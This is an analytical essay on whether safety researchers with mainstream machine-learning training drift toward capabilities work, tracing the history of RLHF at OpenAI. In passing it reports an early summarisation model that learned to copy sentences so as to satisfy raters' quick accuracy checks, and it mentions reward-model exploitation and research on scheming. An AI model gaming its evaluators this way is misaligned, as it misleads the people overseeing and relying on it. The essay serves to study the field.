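# Does safety work by capabilities-trained engineers drift toward capabilities research?

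## What counts as safety work, capabilities work and drift

In 2017, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Five years later, OpenAI used a later version of that method to train ChatGPT, which became a mass-market chatbot.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, is the standard example in a long argument about AI safety research. Much of that research comes from people who trained in mainstream machine learning, where success mostly means a better score on some task, and many of them work at the companies that build the strongest models. Critics say that such people drift into making AI more capable. Defenders reply that the drift is small, that it would have happened anyway, or that useful safety work can't avoid it. The two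 sides often misunderstand each other because "drift" can mean that researchers change jobs, that they change which problems they work on, or that someone else uses their results for a new purpose.

### Safety research and capabilities research

Safety research is work meant to prevent AI systems from causing harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intended), oversight, interpretability and evaluation. Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to improve AI systems' general abilities, such as reasoning, coding or knowledge. Because the first definition depends on the researcher's intent and the second on the work's effect, a single project can be both. This overlap makes it harder to count the researchers on each side, but definitions that ruled it out would settle the question of drift without evidence.

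Even the scope of "safety" is disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, distinguish three conceptions of the field. On the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm of any kind from AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception narrows the field to large-scale harms from future systems. The Engineering Conception narrows it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as listing hazards and estimating how likely each one is. They defend the Safety Conception on two grounds. First, it explains why a philosophical argument about power-seeking agents and a technique for spotting anomalous inputs belong to the same field. Second, a field that ranks projects purely by the harm they are expected to prevent will probably prevent more harm than one that excludes some projects in advance.

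The choice of conception affects what counts as drift. If a researcher stops studying deceptive AI and starts building filters against hate speech, then on the Catastrophic Conception she has left safety for product work, while on the Safety Conception she is still doing safety work on a different harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a good case about who belongs in the field, but it leaves the question of drift open, since a project can aim at reducing harm and still speed up AI progress.

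### Four ways to draw the line

The obvious way to sort a project is by its effects. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) picture each model as a point on a graph, with a safety measure on one axis and general capability on the other. A researcher who starts from model A can raise its safety score and leave its capability unchanged (model B), or raise both (model C). The added capability in model C is a "capabilities externality", a side effect that may later help or harm safety. This happens easily with truthfulness, because a model can become more truthful by knowing more facts, by judging better how sure it should be (calibration), or by being more honest. Knowing more facts is a gain in capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

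Richard Ngo, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, doubts that anyone can sort research into safety and capabilities. In *Defining alignment research* (2024), he argues that important research connects fields in ways nobody foresaw, as Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led to principles for all of life. Safety research can also have effects beyond safety. Scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided, can catch misbehaviour and can also yield better training data. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, lets people inspect a model and may also help them get more capable behaviour from it. Researchers disagree about which effects are good because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Ngo classes most machine-learning research as "applications research", which improves performance in a narrow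 domain and generalises little, rather than as safety or capabilities research. Head-counts that treat everyone outside safety as a capabilities researcher are therefore misleading.

Doubts about whether such a distinction can hold are older than AI safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes John von Neumann's 1955 prediction that a separation of useful from harmful subjects in any technology "would probably diffuse into nothing in a decade". *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) concedes that there is no canonical line between safety and capabilities work. It instead proposes scoring a portfolio of funded work from 0 to 1 by how closely it tracks general capability, with a ceiling above which the fund would not pay. That seems right in principle, since some work can clearly belong to one category even if the boundary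 is blurred. But someone has to measure the score, and benchmarks leave room for safetywashing, which is presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety.

A commenter on *Defining alignment research* argued that researchers know their own motives better than the long-run impact of their work, and that someone who is merely curious about neural networks is doing basic science. But outsiders can't observe those motives directly, and the aim itself can be hard to define. In the online discussion *Alignment and capabilities*, one participant argued that if alignment means getting a system to do what its user intends, then a chess program that wins more often is better aligned, because the user wanted it to win. Another replied that alignment concerns what the AI is trying to do, and that advances such as faster chips and better optimisers contribute nothing to it. The first participant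 was not fully persuaded, because extra computing power had made GPT-4 follow its users' intentions better than GPT-3 did.

Ngo himself proposes classifying research by its method. Most machine-learning research is meant to improve a model's average performance, while alignment researchers worry about its worst behaviour, which may be very rare. Most of it also studies behaviour from the outside, while Ngo thinks alignment requires explaining the cognition behind it. Together, the two contrasts form a three-by-three grid. Scaling (building ever larger models) is in one corner, and agent foundations (the abstract theory of reasoning agents) is in the opposite corner. RLHF is one cell away from scaling, and scalable oversight is in the middle cell.

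Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, similarly distinguishes alignment research from mainstream research by its standard of evidence. Mainstream researchers show what a system can do on average, while alignment researchers have to show what nobody can make it do, even in the worst case. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found worst-case or adversarial results in only four and independent verification in none. Ten papers and one coder cannot establish a rate (the 95% interval around the four in ten runs from about 17% to 69%), but they are enough to show that papers can carry the alignment label without meeting this standard.

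Team labels are easy to observe, but safety teams and capabilities teams work in the same companies. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared this to a world where Exxon and Greenpeace go to the same parties, and noted that two of the biggest safety teams were inside what were then the two biggest capabilities companies. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" (new training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless) and "alignment science" (the study of how well such methods work and whether models are really aligned). Anthropic puts RLHF in the second group. It acknowledges that such methods often make money, but maintains that RLHF was still safety research because later safety methods depended on it. Computing budgets don't separate the activities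 either. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use.

Whether RLHF counts as safety work depends on the criterion. It was safety research by intent, but it was both safety and capabilities research by effect, since it made language models more obedient and better at carrying out tasks. Its method is close to ordinary engineering. Its label was safety work at first, but it later became a routine part of building products. Anyone who says that safety researchers "ended up doing capabilities" therefore has to say which criterion they are using.

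### Career drift, topic drift and spillover

Career drift is the movement of people who entered AI to do safety work into capabilities jobs. Researchers could test for it by taking everyone who joined a safety programme in a given year, counting how many hold capabilities jobs five years later, and comparing that with the number who moved from capabilities to safety. It would count against career drift if most of the cohort stayed in safety, if the flows in both directions were equal, or if those who left had never meant to do safety work. A list of well-known people who left is weak evidence, because there is no matching list of people who stayed.

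Topic drift happens when people stay in safety jobs but choose problems ever closer to capabilities research, so the evidence for it has to concern the problems they choose. It would count as evidence of topic drift if readers who did not know the dates judged a team's later projects closer to capabilities work than its earlier ones. A stable mix would be evidence against it. However, safety problems change as models do. A researcher who supervises coding agents today works nearer to a commercial product than one who studied toy games ten years ago, but some of the danger now comes from coding agents. A shift in topics is therefore only weak evidence of drift until somebody has ruled out a matching shift in the risks.

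Spillover is the use of a safety result to build more capable or more profitable AI, whatever its authors intended. Good evidence would be a developer's account of using the method, along with an experiment showing that the developer's model gets worse without it. It would count against spillover if developers tried the method and dropped it, or found that it improved neither performance nor sales. A citation in a capabilities paper is weak evidence either way.

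Career drift, topic drift and spillover can each occur without the others. Career drift occurs alone if an interpretability researcher takes a job speeding up training runs, while her old group keeps working on the same problems and no developer uses its results. Topic drift occurs alone if a team that set out to study deception gradually turns to raising scores on reasoning tests, under the same name and with the same staff, but never invents anything that works well enough for others to adopt. Spillover occurs alone if a theorist spends a whole career on one safety problem and a company then discovers that the solution improves its products. The ChatGPT case is mainly one of spillover, and by itself it does not show that anyone changed jobs or problems.

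### What "capabilities-trained" adds

A capabilities-trained researcher is one who learned research or engineering in mainstream machine learning. If this training causes drift, the same people would have drifted less with a different education. Nobody can observe that directly, so the next best option is to compare them with safety researchers who came from mathematics, philosophy or other fields, ideally in the same workplace and the same years. If both groups drift equally, the training does not explain the drift.

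Without the comparison, other explanations fit equally well. People who like measurable progress may choose machine learning, and would have chosen similar problems whatever they had studied. The workplace may also influence which problems people choose. In *Anonymous advice*, a collection of views from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours on whether people worried about AI should take capabilities jobs, one adviser says that staff at capabilities labs tend to "have or develop" the view that alignment will be fairly easy. The adviser suspects motivated reasoning and conformity, but "have or develop" covers both people who were optimistic before they joined and people who became optimistic at the lab. Ngo observes that alignment researchers with closer ties to mainstream machine learning take a broader view of which research is valuable. That could be because of their training or temperament,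 or because the broader view is right.

Safety researchers without a background in machine learning may also advance capabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose agent-foundations work was largely mathematical, kept research secret because its staff thought it might do so. Few sources compare researchers with different backgrounds. Most of the available evidence is about safety researchers in general, or about labs, so it is only indirect evidence of how researchers' training affects their work.

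### Differential progress and replaceability

A safety project that raises capabilities may still be worth doing if it makes differential progress, meaning that it advances safety more than it advances general capability. *Differential technology development* describes a related but broader principle for technology policy, which is to speed up technologies that reduce risk and hold back those that increase it. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers measure a method's effects on both the safety goal and general capability, then show that the balance has improved. Their example is anomaly detection in image classifiers. More accurate classifiers tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so a method that improves detection only by improving accuracy adds nothing beyond what capabilities research would have supplied. Some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy.

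The procedure is hard to apply because safety and capability have no common unit. Ten points on a robustness test and two on a reasoning test can't form a meaningful ratio until somebody specifies how much risk each point adds or removes.

There is also disagreement about how strict to be. Hendrycks and Mazeika reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study long-term problems. They say that plenty of neglected problems can already be studied and that the rest of the field will supply stronger models anyway. Anthropic holds that safety researchers need frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, because some dangers may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. The disagreement then depends largely on whether safety researchers can get adequate access to frontier models built by others. *Key takeaways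 from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that alignment researchers, whose own work a strict rule would stop, generally disagreed that work with some chance of advancing capabilities should not go ahead.

Replaceability is the degree to which others would soon have done the same work anyway. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) applies the idea to charity jobs. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the next candidate would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week by taking the job. In research, the replacement would usually have done the work later, so the difference is how much sooner it gets done. If another lab would have developed RLHF within a year, RLHF's inventors brought its consequences forward by at most a year.

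80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) retreated from the organisation's earlier enthusiasm for the replaceability argument. The argument shows that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. An employer may find no substitute, the best candidate may be far better than the runner-up, and a runner-up who isn't hired will do other work that has its own effects. The organisation also regretted having used the argument as a partial defence of harmful jobs. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* makes a related objection about work at the frontier. It argues that few people there do the work that matters and the best are not interchangeable, so a safety-minded researcher who takes a capabilities job believing that someone equally good would otherwise fill it is probably wrong.

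The discount applies to benefits as well as harms. If others would soon have devised RLHF, its inventors did less to speed up AI, but they also deserve less credit for the safety research that built on it. The discount is probably larger for commercially valuable methods, because many more people have reason to look for a method that makes products better than for one that only makes them safer. The safety results most prone to spillover are therefore likely to be the ones that others would have found soonest.

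## Why training and incentives might steer researchers' choice of problem

Topic drift depends on what researchers choose to work on next, unlike spillover, which depends on how other people use a result. Suppose an engineer who learned her skills by training language models joins a safety team and has to pick a project. She could try to raise a model's score on a test of truthfulness, or she could look for signs that a model hides its intentions from the people testing it. She already has the skills for the truthfulness project, and she would know within days whether it was working. A conference would probably accept the paper, her employer could use the result, and her colleagues would recognise it as good work. Any one of these reasons could lead her to choose that project, though there are opposing considerations for each. Most of the evidence on the strength of these reasons comes from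 other sciences.

### Skills and the cost of changing direction

Researchers' existing skills make some problems easier to attempt than others. Someone who can already run large training jobs can start a new experiment this week, but she would need months of reading before she could contribute to decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. She might choose the experiment even if she cares about safety as much as anyone. *Science of science*, a review of research on how science works, describes scientists in general as mostly risk-averse and inclined to study what they already know.

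The further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work tends to have. Hill and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2025, found this "pivot penalty" across millions of papers and patents. The penalty also appeared after outside shocks such as the COVID-19 pandemic, which makes it less likely that it comes only from researchers who change topic because they are stuck.

A reviewer of an earlier version, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the benefits of pivoting needed more exploration. The reviewer also suggested other explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in journal preferences, and questioned the use of journals rather than fields. This last point matters for AI because safety and capabilities papers often appear at the same conferences, so a measure based on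 publication venues would barely detect a move between the two.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) documents a penalty for changing discipline as early as doctoral admissions, before applicants have built up the expertise and contacts that an established scientist loses by moving. Students who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A recommendation letter from someone who had published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty, though the evidence is only suggestive.

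AI safety has programmes that supply such contacts. The best known, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), connects early-career researchers with mentors, and its applications rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. If mentors help as much in safety as letter writers seem to in doctoral admissions, these programmes could offset much of the disadvantage of taking up an unfamiliar safety problem. They would also draw newcomers towards whatever the mentors already study.

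Money can change scientists' direction too, but it takes a lot. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examined scientists' responses when the US National Institutes of Health set money aside for a topic and invited applications. Scientists were more likely to apply when more money was on offer and when the topic was similar to their earlier work, but similarity mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

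According to an abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a funder had to offer four times as much, or an extra $1 million a year, to shift a scientist's direction by one standard deviation. Myers called this a qualitatively small difference. According to the published abstract, which mentions only "a substantial amount of funding", the expense may be worth it because the scientists who pursue targeted grants seem to be more productive.

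I would not expect the dollar figure to carry over to AI.

A biomedical laboratory that changes topic may need new equipment and staff, while an AI researcher can often make do with new data and code. The finding that similarity matters more than money is more likely to hold, but it doesn't easily support a simple account of drift. The difficulty of switching topics explains why a newcomer from mainstream machine learning would choose a safety problem that looks familiar, but it should also discourage someone who has spent five years studying deception from moving to reasoning tests. If skills were the main cause, the pull towards capabilities would be strongest just after a person entered safety and would weaken as she built up a record there, so something else must be causing a team's projects to move steadily closer to capabilities research over many years.

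### Fast feedback and visible results

A benchmark is a standard test that gives a model a score. With a good benchmark, an engineer can change the model, run the test, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat. She may do this dozens of times before a colleague whose problem has no benchmark learns whether his first idea worked. Mainstream machine learning trains people to work this way, so they may come to prefer problems that allow it. Rare, worst-case failures are a poor fit because a model can score well on average while the failure that matters never appears in the test.

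Fast feedback can draw researchers towards safety problems as well as capabilities. A good benchmark for detecting sabotage, for example, would draw people to that problem. The direction depends on what researchers have learned to measure, and on whether a safety score can go up simply because the model became more capable. Also measuring each method's effect on general capability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika propose, would weaken the pull towards capabilities.

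Careers reward visible results, and researchers can produce them faster on familiar topics. One reason, according to *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, is that specialists find it easier to become known within a particular community. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive 10% of scientists switched topics less than average in the first 12 years of their careers and more than average after that. This doesn't show that staying on one topic makes young scientists productive, since, as the paper points out, some may switch because their first topic was too hard to make progress on.

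AI tools may strengthen researchers' preference for familiar problems. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study by James Evans and colleagues in which scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who did not, and advanced faster in their careers. The tools also favoured established fields over new ideas. Coding agents probably affect safety researchers in a similar way, because agents can run a well-defined experiment more easily than they can work out which experiment to run.

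Safety researchers depend less on academic publishing than most scientists do, which weakens this pressure. Many post their work on the web forum LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time at the frontier. The AI professor David Krueger has reported that safety researchers outside universities give several reasons for avoiding machine-learning conferences, including that they already work with everybody they want to talk to. Researchers who avoid these conferences have little reason to choose topics to please reviewers. They still care about their reputations, though, and some topics also earn more recognition than others on forums and social networks.

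### Employers, pay and computing power

Employers influence the choice of problem because they control the models, the computing power and the salaries. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, and the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer. Krueger says many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models, although some company employees report having little more access than academics. A company has an obvious reason to favour safety projects that also improve its products, and researchers who want a large share of its computing power have a reason to propose such projects.

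Companies also decide what their staff may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that most of their comments were about appearances. "It definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on," the employee said. This is direct testimony about how people choose problems, but it comes from one anonymous person at one company. It also doesn't establish drift towards capabilities, since someone who drops a project that would embarrass her employer may take up a different safety problem. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, but suspects this would be different now.

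Some researchers will give up money to work on what they like. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, studied postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers at once. Some firms let their scientists publish and pursue their own research agendas, and others did not. Stern compared the offers made to each person and found that the jobs with more scientific freedom paid less. Comparing salaries across different people would mislead, because better scientists may get both more money and more freedom. Suppose a strong biologist is offered $90,000 with freedom and $100,000 without it, and a weaker biologist is offered only $70,000 without it. The job with freedom pays more than the $85,000 average for jobs without it, even though the strong biologist would have to give up $10,000 to take it.

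This makes it plausible that people choose AI safety because they care about it, since those who care enough about a problem may accept lower pay to work on it. But the biologists accepted lower pay for freedom rather than to work on a particular problem, and a researcher with complete freedom might well use it to satisfy her curiosity about how to make models reason better.

Mission-driven donors reduce the sacrifice. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to very powerful AI, according to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds. Safety researchers at non-profits such as Apollo and Redwood Research can work without having a product to sell. They still have to interest a donor, so donors' views about which problems matter replace commercial preferences.

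### What colleagues count as good research

Researchers also learn from their colleagues what a good result looks like. The closest evidence comes from AI ethics, a neighbouring field that deals largely with harms AI already causes. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), which draws on 75 interviews with researchers, developers, open-source contributors and activists, reports that ethics practices based on automation and numbers gained some legitimacy among technologists, while those based on people's lived experience did not. If safety teams judge work the same way, a measured failure rate will earn more respect than a conceptual argument about the same danger. That would change the form of safety research, but it would move its topics closer to capabilities research only where capabilities were the easiest things to measure.

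Some critics say computer scientists discourage research on whole subjects. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the editors of a special issue of the journal *First Monday* describe papers about power in the AI industry that had struggled to find a publisher. Earlier reviewers had complained that such papers were too negative about the community or generalised too much about people. However, the editors had sought out papers that had not found a publisher, so their sample was not typical, and some of the reviewers may have been right.

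Colleagues can also pull researchers away from capabilities. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language experiments of about 50 years ago. They worry that a tight-knit group of authors, all concerned about powerful AI, will read too much into signs of rogue behaviour. Pressure from such colleagues would lead people towards alarming safety topics, whether or not the evidence was good.

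Fashion can draw researchers to a topic without obviously moving them towards capabilities work. One example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations. Dan Hendrycks has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, have noted that students need advisers and funders need people to fund. On these accounts, incentives moved researchers from one kind of safety or language research to another.

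A team can resist these pressures by adopting a rule against projects that would advance capabilities. The rule works only if members can predict which projects those are and are willing to give up promising work. Ngo's doubts about sorting research by its effects apply fully to that prediction. In surveys, alignment researchers have generally rejected a strict version of the rule, so only teams that already agree with it are likely to follow it.

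### An ethnography of the safety community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied these social influences within AI safety in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in the same special issue of *First Monday*. The paper is an ethnography, a study of a community through close observation of its practices. Ahmed told Hendrix that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field. The researchers wanted to know how a small, close community would use that money and how outsiders came to join it.

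They looked at four places where the community recruits people and produces knowledge. A talk notice from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) lists these as career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Their main claim is that recruitment and research reinforce each other. Their example is an imagined computer science student who reads about superintelligence in a campus group, finds the forums and decides to devote a career to reducing AI risk. The student then joins a technology company, builds large language models, and reads safety papers in the evenings.

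The imagined student's path resembles the career drift that critics describe, since a concern about safety leads to a capabilities job. Ahmed and colleagues say that real people follow similar paths, but they don't estimate how many do, or how many end up in safety jobs instead. Money can bring people in without changing their beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors took grants that freed them from a term's teaching and thought of the money as just another grant.

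Navaie's summary of the ethnography describes a community that gains influence through close networks and shared jargon, relies heavily on trust and reputation, and risks becoming a monoculture. Those habits could help keep members on safety problems when an employer would prefer something else, but they could also spread a mistake quickly. If respected members decided that some capability-enhancing method was essential to safety, others might adopt the view without testing it, and outsiders who disagreed would struggle to be heard.

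The ethnography is better evidence of how the community passes on its ideas than of how its members choose problems. Ahmed and colleagues did not aim to track individual researchers' topics over time. They also deliberately left parallel communities such as AI ethics largely aside, so it is unclear whether the close networks are peculiar to AI safety or normal for a young specialism. They wrote as critics of the field, for an issue about the concentration of power in AI, and the issue's contributors reviewed one another's papers. Their observations may still be accurate, but a sympathetic observer might have described the same trust and shared language as efficient collaboration. A companion project, which the Princeton CITP notice describes as still in progress, looked at the daily work of alignment researchers, which is closer to the question of topic choice.

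### Which way the pull goes

Skills narrow the range of problems a researcher is likely to attempt, but they don't determine whether she works on safety or capabilities. An engineer who can train a model to write better code can also train one to find flaws in another model's code. Her choice depends on what her benchmarks measure, who pays her and whose respect she wants. Topic drift is therefore plausible, especially in companies where solving the safety problems with the best benchmarks also improves the product. Its size is unknown because the estimates from other sciences are for biologists and grant applicants, who face quite different obstacles to changing direction.

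Comparing capabilities-trained staff with teammates from other fields could help show whether training or employers' incentives matter more. If training matters more, the two groups' choices of problem should differ most when they first arrive. If incentives matter more, everyone on the team should shift in the same direction, whatever they studied, and shift back after leaving for a non-profit.

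## How OpenAI's early safety researchers built RLHF and scaled language models

Between 2017 and 2022, OpenAI's safety researchers worked under most of the pressures that could cause topic drift. Their employer owned the models and paid for the computing power, they could measure results quickly, and good results improved the company's products. They began by teaching a simulated robot to do backflips and ended by training language models for OpenAI's paying customers. Some of them also led the work on GPT-3, the language model those customers were using. Several of the people involved have explained their reasons, and they had planned much of this work in advance, although it looks from outside like a slide from safety into capabilities research.

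### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, and somebody usually has to write the formula for that reward. This is easy for a video game with a score, but nobody knows how to write a good formula for cleaning a table. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues learned the reward from people's choices instead.

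A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, gives every clip a score. The researchers assume that the bigger the gap between two scores, the more likely a person is to prefer the clip with the higher one:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Here r_a and r_b are the scores of clips a and b. If the scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that the person prefers a. If a scores one point more than b, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the chance is 1 divided by 1.37, or 73%. A two-point gap gives 88%. The formula depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions. Chess rating systems similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

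The reward model's scores are meaningless at first, and training adjusts them until the model assigns high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If a scores one point higher than b, the penalty is 0.31 when the person chooses a and 1.31 when they choose b, so surprising choices move the scores more. To account for careless mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which lowers the predicted probability of choosing a from 73% to about 71%.

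The system then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score in place of a game's score. People compare clips of its new behaviour, and those comparisons improve the reward model. Researchers have to keep collecting comparisons because a system that trains for long against a fixed reward model may arrive at behaviour that scores well only because the reward model is wrong about it.

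With language models, people compare pieces of text instead of clips. Researchers also subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the model from straying too far from its original way of writing. The penalty is β × log(π/ρ), where π is the probability the model now gives to a piece of text, ρ is the probability the original model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model becomes ten times as likely as before to write a certain answer and β is 0.1, the answer loses about 0.23 points, because the natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3. Without a penalty like this, the model can start producing strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

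In 2017, the method needed only fifteen minutes to five hours of human feedback for most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks, and about an hour for the backflip. Other researchers had been training systems on human ratings and rankings since at least 2011, and Christiano and colleagues describe their algorithm as following the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014. They made that approach work with large neural networks on much harder tasks. Other machine learning researchers could have taken the same step, although the earlier papers don't show how soon somebody would have.

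### Christiano's reasons

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper, explained his motives in a 2023 retrospective. He had been writing about the idea since 2015. He expected any simple way of aligning AI to have people judge a system's actions by their likely results, and then to train the system towards the behaviour they approved of. He never thought the basic version would be enough, because people struggle to foresee the results of complicated actions, and a system might behave well until nobody could stop it.

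Christiano was more interested in remedies for these failures. One was amplification, in which people judge hard tasks with the help of AI systems that handle parts of them. All the remedies needed a system that could learn from slow, expensive human judgement, and most machine-learning researchers then thought even this first step was impractical. Christiano wanted to show that it was practical so that he and others could work on the harder problems.

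The 2017 paper largely supports Christiano's account. It cites concerns about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems, and presents communicating human goals to these systems as a step towards addressing those concerns. The same passage adds that solving the communication problem would greatly expand the uses of reinforcement learning. Christiano and his co-authors therefore presented both the safety motive and the method's usefulness from the start, so he did not add the safety motive later to excuse a commercial method.

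Christiano's plan also included language models from the start. When he joined OpenAI in 2017, he considered using a program to imitate human raters, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real people would make a more convincing demonstration. Amodei had come from Google, where he had helped write a well-known list of open problems in AI safety. That summer Christiano tried the method on an older type of language model with Alec Radford, who went on to create the first GPT model, but the results were too poor to pursue. He had hoped for a language version by the middle of 2018 and a first attempt at amplification by the end of that year.

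Another researcher, Geoffrey Irving, arrived in 2017 with a plan for "debate", in which two AI systems argue and a person judges who is right. Debate requires language, so Irving built a bigger team to train language models on human feedback. OpenAI didn't sell access to a language model until 2020, so commercial demand can't easily explain this shift to language.

### From summaries to ChatGPT

The team published its first language results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which applied RLHF to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Raters saw four continuations of a text and picked the best. When the goal was a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, people preferred the writing of a model tuned on 5,000 of these choices to the original model's 86% of the time.

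The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 choices by raters, the model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source and skip the irrelevant opening. Raters preferred the results to summaries written by people, but liked them no better than the first three sentences of the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, and that the model had learned to pass that test. The researchers agreed with the raters on only 46% of four-way summary choices, but with each other on about 60%. This was a mild, harmless case of the problem Christiano expected with the plain version of RLHF, because the model had learned to produce what its judges would approve rather than what the researchers wanted.

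In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tackled this by working much more closely with the raters. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and checked regularly that the raters agreed with them. With about 65,000 comparisons, they trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters whose summaries raters preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the improvement came from longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered the preference by only about five points. Stiennon and colleagues gave as a long-term reason for the work that AI systems' mistakes will become harder to spot and more dangerous as the systems take on more important tasks.

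By then Irving had moved to DeepMind and Christiano was running the team. The method now seemed good enough to use in real products, and some team members started applying it to OpenAI's. Ryan Lowe came to lead this work, which grew into a separate team. Christiano went back to theoretical research in early 2021, and Jan Leike, another author of the 2017 paper, succeeded him.

The product work led to InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, and it often failed to do what users asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help correct this. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors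 ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons and takes much less work than comparing the answers two at a time. Reinforcement learning then trained the model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included some well-chosen examples. InstructGPT's final training runs used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done.

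The small model was better than GPT-3 at doing what people asked, which is what the raters were judging, but it was not more capable in every sense. RLHF lowered scores on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and the researchers had to mix some of GPT-3's original training back in to recover most of the loss. They called such a loss an "alignment tax" and wanted to keep it low, because companies might otherwise prefer models that were more capable and less aligned.

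InstructGPT's safety gains were uneven. On tasks meant to use only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more when asked to be toxic, and it was no less biased on two standard tests. The contractors had ranked helpfulness above harmlessness during training. Ouyang and colleagues counted this as alignment research because they aimed to make a general-purpose model follow people's intentions and wanted methods that would also work on future systems. They conceded that they could learn little from InstructGPT about problems that arise only with superhuman AI, but they got quick feedback on what worked. They also noted that this approach forced them to keep pace with progress in machine learning.

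OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people disagree about how much RLHF contributed to its success. A commenter on Christiano's retrospective argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that no other capabilities-focused lab had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, whose staff were largely the same people. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also become much more capable. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to the release of a free-standing chat assistant that ordinary people could easily use, when few of them knew how good language models already were. He thought a model that simply imitated good conversations would have had much the same effect.

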